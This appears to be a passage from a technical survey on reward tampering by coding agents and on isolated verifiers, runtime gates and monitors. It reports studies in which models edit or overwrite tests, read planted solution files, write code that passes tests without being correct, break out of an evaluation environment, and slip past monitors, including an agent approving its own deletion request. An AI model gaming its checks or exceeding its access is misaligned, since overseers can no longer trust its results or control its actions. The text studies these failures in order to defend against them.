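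Let G be the agent's true return in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest returns any policy could achieve there. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. It is M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror image, so the two regrets add up to M − m. If the best policy collects 9 over ten steps and the worst collects 1, the regrets add up to 8, so the agent falls short by 4 or more in at least one of the worlds. In general, no agent can guarantee that its regret stays below half of the largest possible regret. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records uses a similar pair of worlds that the learner cannot tell apart.

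To escape this result, a designer must know something about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. For a coding agent, a safe state might be a test run on a machine the agent has never touched. Even with these assumptions, and in environments made easy in other ways, agents that tried to infer the true reward could do almost as badly as possible.

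The paper investigates two further remedies. One gives the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in, so that a corrupt state is not the only source of information about itself. The other, quantilisation, adds randomness to the agent's choices so that it optimises the observed reward less aggressively. Quantilisation helps if states with high true reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

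### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to find where an agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, so each path from an action to the reward shows a way the action can affect the reward. On the intended path, the agent changes the date function, whose behaviour determines the reward. On another path, the agent changes the tests that determine the reward. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to change the tests if no path to the reward runs through them. If there is such a path, the agent may have a reason to change them, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does.

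A developer can cut the path by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for agents that would have no reason to tamper even if they could. Their main proposal changes how a planning agent scores its plans. Ordinarily, an agent at time k adds up the rewards that it expects to receive at later times t, each computed by the reward function that will be in force at that time. The proposal is to compute them all with the reward function in force now:

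Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ represents the reward function's settings at that time. An agent that considers overwriting the date tests would judge the outcome by the current tests. The function being tested would still crash on 29 February, so the plan would score 0.

The agent's view of its own future also matters. In the paper's example, a simulated agent moves rocks and diamonds on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself from certain squares. A standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

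If an agent judges plans by its current reward function and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. It has then protected the reward function from correction as well as from tampering. If the agent instead plans as though its present goal will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

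This last design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on the function's later settings. The first assumption fails if, for example, other parties inspect the agent's goal before deciding whether to cooperate with it. For the agent that foresees changes to its goal, the analysis also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.

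Current coding agents pose a more basic difficulty because RLVR adjusts them after their output has been checked, rather than making them score predicted outcomes with an explicit reward function. A developer can get part of the same effect by restoring the original tests before scoring, so that editing the tests doesn't increase the agent's reward.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. Such an agent gains nothing by falsifying the feedback, but the designer must specify correctly how feedback relates to the user's wishes. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

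Tampering with a check's inputs needs a different remedy because it can leave the reward function intact. One option is to reward what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors currently show. A robot rewarded for collecting diamonds would still know it had collected none if it taped pictures of diamonds to its own camera. This approach works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress.

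### Rating actions that the agent does not take

If a supervisor rates each action before the agent carries it out, the action can't influence its own rating, but the agent has to wait for a person at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other (the query). Training then adjusts the policy according to the query's rating. This rating, or approval, accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to learn which action has the highest approval at each step.

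Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an honest repair, with an approval of 1, and a tampering action, with an approval of 0. The tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, the repair gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, half of the ratings still have 10 added, but this depends on the action taken, not on the action being rated. The average rating is 1 + 5 = 6 for the repair and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so the repair leads by 1, as it does in the true ratings.

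The general proof is nearly as short. Let δ be the true approval of query k in state s, let c be the amount that tampering adds, and let π be the policy. The expected training update is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

The last term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The probabilities of all possible queries must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. This makes the product's second factor zero, so only the true approval remains.

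Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing them. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The two approval agents in the table used the same learning algorithm.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
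|---|---|---|
| Standard training on observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard training on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent trained with decoupled approval tampered as often as one whose reward was secure. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval, because an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't try to create opportunities for tampering, though it takes those it meets. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, the tampering rate was 12%.

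The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it eventually learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes. Penalizing detected tampering still leaves the agent a reward for tampering that goes undetected.

The method assumes accurate approval, which in the experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards. It also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. This second assumption fails if an action can raise the ratings of queries about that same action. It also fails if an agent overwrites a test suite to pass everything, because this replaces the ratings with a constant that carries no information until someone restores the tests.

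Rating an action that was never carried out is also difficult in practice, because the supervisor must predict its effects. For a bug fix, the natural way to learn those effects is to run the code, which again requires an isolated environment.

### Giving agents tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure how often agents exploit tests within their reach, because someone usually has to decide whether a particular program is a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, so that an agent cannot pass honestly. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 for some input must return 5. The other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and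 stop if it finds a flawed one. An agent that passes must have violated the description or edited the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

A language model wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original human repair or the unchanged program could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They added 103 shorter programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

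When agents could read and write the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests. Cheating was much rarer on the short puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one changed value.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to near zero. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs written broadly enough to accommodate unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer run the tests to find their mistakes.

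Read-only access was a compromise in which the researchers restored any altered tests before scoring, so editing them achieved nothing, and honest performance recovered. An agent could still read the expected answers and write special cases for them, so how much read-only access helps depends on how the model cheats. On the tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the successful cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, most of which leave the test files unchanged. Zhong and colleagues recommend hidden or read-only tests wherever developers can use them.

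Instructions had a less predictable effect. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest wording and 1% with the strictest, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest wording. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents flag a task for a person and stop worked better for some models. It cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%.

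### Grading in a separate container

An agent needs tests to work with, but they need not be the ones that decide its score. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark that often separates the two kinds of test. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as updating an interpreter for the programming language Lua to support successive versions of the language. Many requests come with public tests that the agent can run as often as it likes. The verifier grades the work on its own cases, most of which are hidden.

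After each step, the software that runs the benchmark copies the agent's files into a separate container, an environment with its own files and processes. Because the agent's code might be hostile, the verifier there rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a restricted user account that can't read the expected answers or write to the reward file. The verifier then stops any processes the agent's code has left running before it computes the score. The step earns zero if the build fails, fewer tests run than should have, or grading exceeds its time limit.

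These measures meet two of Anderson's demands, that the check always be invoked and that nothing alter it, but they make it harder to keep the check small, as he also demands. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers during development and added another check after each successful attack. These additions make a verifier harder to exploit, but they also give a reviewer more code to examine. The successful attacks on early versions show how easily a careful designer can miss something.

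The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks and passed 56.8% of individual steps. Zeng and colleagues don't report a hacking rate for these models, so the results don't show how much hacking the isolation prevented. They do show why an agent's own report can't replace the verifier, which failed 57% of the steps that agents declared complete without mentioning a shortcoming.

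Passing the public tests did not guarantee that the code was correct. In one attempt to build a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered the layout of floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

### Recording planted shortcuts

Isolation aims to make tampering impossible, so it gives little information about what an agent would do if it had the chance. The same machinery can also be used to leave an opportunity open on purpose and record which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) places a wrapper around a text-based game, and every action the agent takes passes through it. The game contains planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution or a bug in the rules. The wrapper applies a fixed rule to each action and records whether the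 action used a shortcut. It is always invoked, as Anderson demanded, but it records actions without blocking them.

Across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, models hacked in an average of 17.2% of runs, where a run was three consecutive games. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited a planted bug in 34.8% of runs, but altered the instructions their opponent would read in only 3.8%. The shortcuts were in different games and were not equally hard to find, so this is weak evidence that models prefer exploiting a flaw to altering something.

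In a separate experiment with five models, an explicit ban on hacking reduced it but did not end it, and telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference. Most models hacked more as the games became harder.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 practical command-line tasks. Each environment contains an extra folder with the reference solution and the grading tests, plus a notice that agents should not explore it. The operating system reports every access to the planted files. The researchers ran five agents without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened or changed a planted file.

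| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

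The general warning to avoid unintended solutions is the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a leak would close it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was higher with it than without it. Even with the most specific warning, which named the folder, Gemini opened or changed the files in about one run in six. Ordinary file permissions would have prevented this for every model, as long as they held.

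Roth and colleagues describe their measurement as sound but not complete. Every recorded access took place, but an agent that found some other shortcut counts as honest, so the rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking. An access is also not always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The watcher counts this run the same as one in which the agent silently copied the answer.

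Hacking rates also vary greatly with the kind of opportunity. The same researchers ran four of these models on two older benchmarks, and the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench but at most 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one planted shortcut is therefore poor evidence that a model can safely have write access to its own grader.

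### Wrong work behind a secure check

Isolation depends on the software that provides it. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roth and colleagues cite this case, among others, as evidence that models can hack their evaluation environments. But even perfect isolation would leave a problem unrelated to access.

In the causal diagram for the coding agent, a designer can remove the path from the agent's actions through the tests to the reward. The path through the repaired code has to stay, because the reward must depend on the work. If the tests accept some wrong repairs, that path rewards them too. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat choosing a good reward function as a separate problem, which their remedies for tampering do not solve. An agent that judges its plans by the current tests has no reason to overwrite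 them, but it still has a reason to write whatever they accept. The small model in Moya and colleagues' digit experiment could not alter its verifier, but training still led it to submit wrong answers that passed.

Hiding the tests removes one way of exploiting gaps in their coverage. An agent that can't see the tested date can't write a special case for 29 February 2024. But it may still write a repair that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, which gives the right answer for 2024 and 2028 but wrongly accepts 29 February 2100. If none of the hidden tests covers a year like 2100, the verifier will pass the repair every time, even in its sealed container.

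## Which requirements a deterministic gate can enforce

A verifier in a sealed container scores a repair after the agent has finished. By then the agent may already have deleted a database or sent an email. A gate checks each action before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm that a low score would only record. But a gate can use only the agent's past actions and its proposed next action, which limits the requirements it can enforce. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs long before coding agents existed.

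### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. They treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement.

A safety property is a requirement whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone afterwards. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that

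σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

"Never write to the test files" is a safety property. Any run that violates it contains a first forbidden write, and the run still contains that write even if the agent later restores the file.

A liveness property is a requirement that any finite history can be extended to satisfy. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is an example, because an agent that hasn't run the tests after a thousand steps may still run them on the next. No finite history violates the requirement, so there is no point at which a check could intervene.

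Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The program stops with the right answer" means that it never stops with a wrong answer, a safety property, and that it eventually stops, a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run that is in P or outside P̄. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L. L is a liveness property because otherwise some finite history would have all its continuations in P̄ but outside P. Removing those runs from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible because P̄ is the smallest.

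### Monitors that watch and stop

Schneider proves in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce nothing beyond safety properties if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would violate a requirement. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. (In computer security, "policy" usually means the requirement being enforced, not the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.)

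Such a monitor observes only a single run, so the requirement must be one that each run meets or violates on its own. The monitor can't observe future steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act. A requirement that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

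A monitor can't enforce requirements about the flow of information, because they concern more than a single run. For example, a developer may want the agent's repair not to depend on a leaked answer file. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have written if the file had held something else, which the record of one run doesn't contain. A monitor can only enforce a stricter requirement that implies this one, such as "never open the answer file". Schneider warns that stricter requirements can also forbid harmless behaviour, and the strictest requirement forbids all behaviour.

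The converse is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. One is "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer", since time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program. If the limit is ten program steps, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the step count.

### Ray's theorem

Tool-using agents differ from the programs Schneider had in mind because they usually continue after a refusal, their actions carry data such as names and amounts, and some requirements on them depend on what a text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to gates for such agents.

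Ray's gate is a computable function with three inputs: the history of actions that have taken effect, the action the agent proposes, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, Π. One question might be whether a recipient is on an approved list. The gate allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes another. For the main theorem, Ray assumes that the answers are always correct.

A gate is sound if the actions it lets through satisfy the requirement, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets all the agent's proposed actions through unchanged whenever they would satisfy the requirement. A gate counts as enforcing a requirement only if it is both, because it could be sound just by blocking everything or transparent just by allowing everything.

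Let P be a requirement that at least one run satisfies, and let Good(P) be the set of finite histories that can still continue into a run that satisfies P. Ray's Theorem 1 states that

a deterministic gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

RA[T; Π] is the class of sets that a register automaton can recognise. A register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a name, and counters. T is the kind of test it may apply to the data, such as whether two names are equal or a total is below 100. In words, a gate can enforce a requirement exactly when every violation occurs at a definite moment and the gate has enough memory and the right tests to recognise that moment.

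If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. It runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would turn a good history into a bad one. The gate stops every violation and never blocks a compliant agent.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but P is not a safety property. Then some run x violates P even though every finite prefix of x can be extended to a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the steps of x one by one. For each step n, some compliant run zₙ agrees with x through step n. A transparent gate must allow step n when the agent is following zₙ. The gate is deterministic and has the same inputs when the agent is following x, so it must allow step n there too. It therefore allows all of x, which violates P, contradicting the assumption that the gate is sound.

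The condition on memory follows from a similar argument. A sound and transparent gate allows every step of a good history and blocks the first step that makes a history bad. A history is therefore good exactly when the gate allows all of its steps, so the gate is an automaton that recognises Good(P).

The proof works only if soundness covers whole infinite runs, as in the definition above. Ray's formal definition is weaker and counts only violations that some finite history already establishes. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would be sound for every liveness property and the theorem would be false, so Ray must have intended the stronger definition. Ray also shows that a gate gains nothing by deciding at random, because to be transparent with certainty it would have to allow each step of x with probability one.

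The theorem implies that no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it immediately. Blocking it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm, but if the gate allows it, the agent may never confirm, and the gate can't reverse the payment. Earlier theory describes a stronger mechanism, the edit automaton, which can hold the payment back and release it when the confirmation arrives. This works only where actions can be delayed, so it would fail if, for example, the confirmation had to include a reference number that the bank issues on payment.

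A designer can often replace such a requirement with a similar safety property. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. Similarly, after each payment, a gate can block every action except sending a confirmation, but it can't make the agent send one.

### Three rules for a payments assistant

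Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. One of its rules caps the total that any recipient may receive in a day. Suppose the cap is 100 and the agent proposes transfers of 60, 30 and 20 to the same person on the same day. A single counter is enough to enforce the rule:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
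|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Allow | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | Allow | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 110 | Block | 90 |

The blocked transfer doesn't raise the counter, because the history contains only actions that took effect. A fourth transfer of 10 would go through and bring the total to exactly 100. The gate keeps a separate counter for each pair of recipient and day, so it never has to reset one at midnight. It does need a clock to determine the day, so the clock is part of the trusted base.

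Two transfers of 60 to different people both pass under this rule. If the designer wants to limit total spending, the gate needs one counter for all recipients.

Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant to send anything after the user revokes its access, and a gate can enforce this with one flag. Schneider shows that several monitors for such rules, working together, enforce all their requirements at once, so a designer can write a small rule for each requirement and check it separately.

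The remaining rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. This is also a safety property, since the violation happens when the email is sent and cannot be undone. Looking up the recipient is simple. It is harder to determine reliably whether the text contains personal data, which must be one of the gate's questions Π. A rule that looks for sixteen-digit card numbers always gives the same verdict on the same email, but it misses a number spelled out in words and blocks a harmless order number of the same length. A phrase such as "the neighbour who had the operation last week" may identify someone without matching any pattern.

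Theorem 1 holds here only if the answer is perfect. In practice, a designer can forbid all emails to people who are not on the list, which is sound but blocks many harmless messages. The designer can instead let a fallible judge read the text, but the judge can miss violations and block harmless messages. A later section examines these errors.

### The same test applied to a coding agent

The requirements on the agent that repairs the date function divide in the same way.

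| Requirement | Can a gate enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never write to the test files | Yes | The forbidden action identifies itself |
| Never report success before running the tests | Yes | The history shows whether the tests have run |
| Eventually repair the bug | No | A repair may always come later |
| Do not write code that merely recognises the tests | Only with a reliable judgment of the code | The violation depends on what the code is for |

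A gate needs no memory to enforce the ban on writing to the test files, but it must always be invoked, as Anderson demanded. Schneider illustrates the difficulty with a rule against sending messages, where the designer must identify every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent can write to the test files through shell commands, for example, or through scripts it has written itself.

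To prevent premature reports of success, the gate needs only a single flag, which it sets when the test suite runs. The requirement as written would let an agent run the tests, rewrite the function and then report success on code it never tested. To prevent this, the gate can clear the flag at every edit and set it only when all the tests pass. Even then, the gate guarantees only that the report follows a successful test run, so an agent could still satisfy it with the special-case line for 29 February 2024.

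No gate can make an agent repair a bug. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but not a very useful one. If the agent must repair the bug within 200 actions, a gate can block the 200th action unless that action completes the repair, but blocking it stops the agent and leaves the bug in place. A more useful gate blocks the agent's code from being merged into the main project until a verifier accepts it. The agent may still fail to repair the bug, but this gate keeps failed attempts out of the project as long as the verifier rejects them.

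Code that merely recognises the tests raises the same difficulty as personal data. The violation occurs at a definite moment, when the agent submits the code, so a gate can run at the right time. But a gate that blocked any code containing the text "29 February 2024" would miss an agent that wrote the date as the sixtieth day of 2024, and would stop an honest programmer from mentioning the date in a comment.

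Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules for agents similarly. Some rules can be checked using only the current action, and others require data from earlier in the run. Some also require the time, such as a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. They say their method can't check rules about the meaning of free text.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

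Whether code merely recognises the tests depends partly on what it does with other inputs, and a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits what a gate can determine about that. Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as returning the right answer for every date, and not to properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

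To see why, suppose that someone had a perfect checker for date functions. Take any program and any input, and write a function that runs the program on that input, ignores the result, and then applies the correct calendar rules to the date it was given. This function is correct if the program eventually stops, and incorrect if the program runs forever, because then the function never returns an answer. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program stops on a given input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

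The theorem rules out a gate that reads any proposed repair and always determines correctly whether it works. A gate can still decide properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains a certain date, and properties of the code's behavior on a limited number of inputs under a time limit. For example, the calendar from year 1 to year 9999 has 3,652,059 days. A verifier with a trusted list of answers could test the function on every one, written in a fixed format, and fail it if any call took longer than a millisecond. The test would take about an hour at most and would catch any special case for a single date.

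A check can also accept only programs that it can establish to be correct. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a check meant to admit only programs that eventually stop. It can admit those that stop within 100 steps, but it then refuses every slower program that would also have stopped. A check can instead require a proof along with the program and verify only the proof, as a later section describes.

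A gate that operates while a program runs can also enforce some requirements that can't be checked beforehand. Hamlen and colleagues compare checks made before a program runs with monitoring during the run, using the example of a ban on writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do this, because a program might first carry out a long calculation that may or may not end. A monitor can enforce the ban without predicting what the program will do, because it intervenes when the program is about to write there.

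The same holds for the test files. If the coding agent proposes to run a script, a gate that reads the script can't always tell whether running it would change a test. File permissions solve this because the operating system checks each write as it happens. However, a monitor may detect a violation only after the program has done part of its work, which someone then has to undo.

Hamlen and colleagues also describe a requirement that no monitor can enforce but that a designer can guarantee by altering the program. The program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. Checking this would mean comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file. The designer can instead make the program's directory listings omit the file, which prevents the program from reacting to it and changes nothing if the program would have ignored it anyway. Hiding the tests from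 a coding agent works the same way, because nobody has to determine whether the agent's code depends on expected answers that the agent never sees.

### Rules that a tool can analyse in advance

A gate also enforces a badly written rule as written. A rule that blocks only transfers that are both above 100 and below 50 never blocks anything, and its author may not notice. A tool that checks whether a set of rules can ever block an action would help. Ray shows that such a tool can exist for some rule languages but not others, depending on what the language allows counters to do.

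If the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, no tool can determine beforehand, for every set of rules, whether the rules can ever block anything. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to simulate any computer program. In Ray's construction, each action the agent takes makes the rules carry out one more instruction of a simulated program, and the rules block the action that would end the program. The rules can therefore block something if and only if the program stops, so Turing's result applies again. A gate could still enforce these rules easily, since it has only one instruction to carry out per action.

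The analysis becomes possible if counters only go up, each comparison is between one counter and a constant, and the counters for different recipients don't affect each other. Ray proves that the problem is then in PSPACE, meaning a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may take a very long time.

The daily cap shows why these limits help. Once a counter has passed 100, it can never return to 100 or below, so all totals above 100 are equivalent. The tool therefore has to consider only 102 values: 0 to 100, and one that stands for everything higher. It also needs only a single imaginary recipient, because if any sequence of transfers breaks the cap for someone, the transfers to that person break it by themselves.

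Many practical rules fit within these limits, including spending caps, daily call limits, and requirements to log in before opening a file. A simple rule such as "total refunds must never exceed total payments" does not, because it compares two counters, and the difference between them behaves like a counter that can go down. A gate can still enforce this rule with one subtraction, but Ray's guarantee that a tool can analyse the rules in advance does not cover it.

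### How current systems write their rules

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements on agents. The most common formal basis was temporal logic, which 13 of the studies used. It adds expressions such as "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. The rule about reporting success would read:

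always (report success → at some earlier time, the tests ran).

AgentSpec, one of the systems in the review, uses a simpler form in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test and a response if they hold. Progent, a similar system, restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ray places both under Theorem 1, so they can enforce only safety properties whose conditions a program can check.

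*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a third approach, ContrAgent, which borrows contracts from engineering. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a company's authorisation service supplies valid limits, and the guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the limit. If a refund goes wrong, the contract shows whether the service or the agent was at fault. ContrAgent turns each contract into a finite automaton, which can block actions during a run or score the record afterwards.

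ContrAgent also shows how a gate treats a requirement that contains "eventually", such as a rule that every refund request must eventually receive a reply. While the session continues, the automaton treats an unanswered request as pending, and the gate doesn't block any action because of it. The contract fails only when the session ends without a reply, which is too late for the gate to prevent the failure. A developer can therefore use a gate to enforce rules that something must never happen, and use a verifier that scores the finished run to check whether something that must eventually happen did.

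All of these systems need someone to translate requirements from ordinary language into formal rules, and language models do this poorly. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

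Enforcing a rule about past events also requires a record of those events. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rules flagged every risky action. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

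Richer records allowed more precise rules, such as a check on where a payee's details came from. But an attacker who could plant one line of text in the record defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting the details only from the lookup that had produced them, which caused no extra false alarms.

On a second collection, which contained 483 multi-step attacks, four monitoring programs flagged the same 347 and missed the same 136. This agreement shows how repeatable such rules are. In one missed attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. The rule required an approval before any deletion, and the programs counted the agent's own call as approval.

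## Fixed rules or the judgment of a model

A person reading the record of the missed deletion would notice that the agent had approved its own request, and a language model might detect this too. A model can take into account what a record means, which fixed rules do not, but it can also misinterpret the record, and an agent in training may learn to cause such errors.

### What each side has to offer

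An engineer can read a fixed rule before relying on it and can trace a wrong verdict to the line that produced it. A rule usually runs in a fraction of a second, so a developer can apply it to every attempt in a long training run. Persuasion also has no effect on a rule. For example, adding "this answer is correct" to a wrong answer doesn't change the result of comparing two numbers.

The best argument for using a model is that correct work can take many forms. One half can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%, and a rule treats these as equal only if its author included the conversion. A model can recognise equivalents that nobody listed. It can also attempt questions that nobody knows how to turn into a rule, such as whether an email contains personal data or whether a line of code serves only to pass a test. Many tasks, including most medical advice, also have no answer key that a rule could compare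 answers against.

Like fixed rules, a model-based judge can be deterministic. The choice between them is whether to use criteria that someone wrote down or criteria that a network learned.

### Precision and recall

Two measures keep a verifier's two kinds of error apart. Precision is the fraction of accepted work that is correct, and recall is the fraction of correct work that the verifier accepts:

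precision = (correct and accepted) ÷ (all accepted)

recall = (correct and accepted) ÷ (all correct)

A verifier loses precision when it accepts wrong answers and recall when it rejects correct ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and accepts 516 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 516/520, or 99.2%, and its recall is 516/600, or 86%. In the notation of Moya and colleagues, precision is 1 − q, where q is the hacked share of accepted answers.

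Precision depends on who is answering as well as on the verifier. The verifier in the example accepts 1% of wrong answers. If a weaker model gets only 100 of the 1,000 answers right, the same verifier accepts 86 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 91%. (A gate that asks a model whether an email contains personal data meets the same problem from the other side, since violations are rare and most of its alarms may be false.)

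### How often rules refuse correct answers

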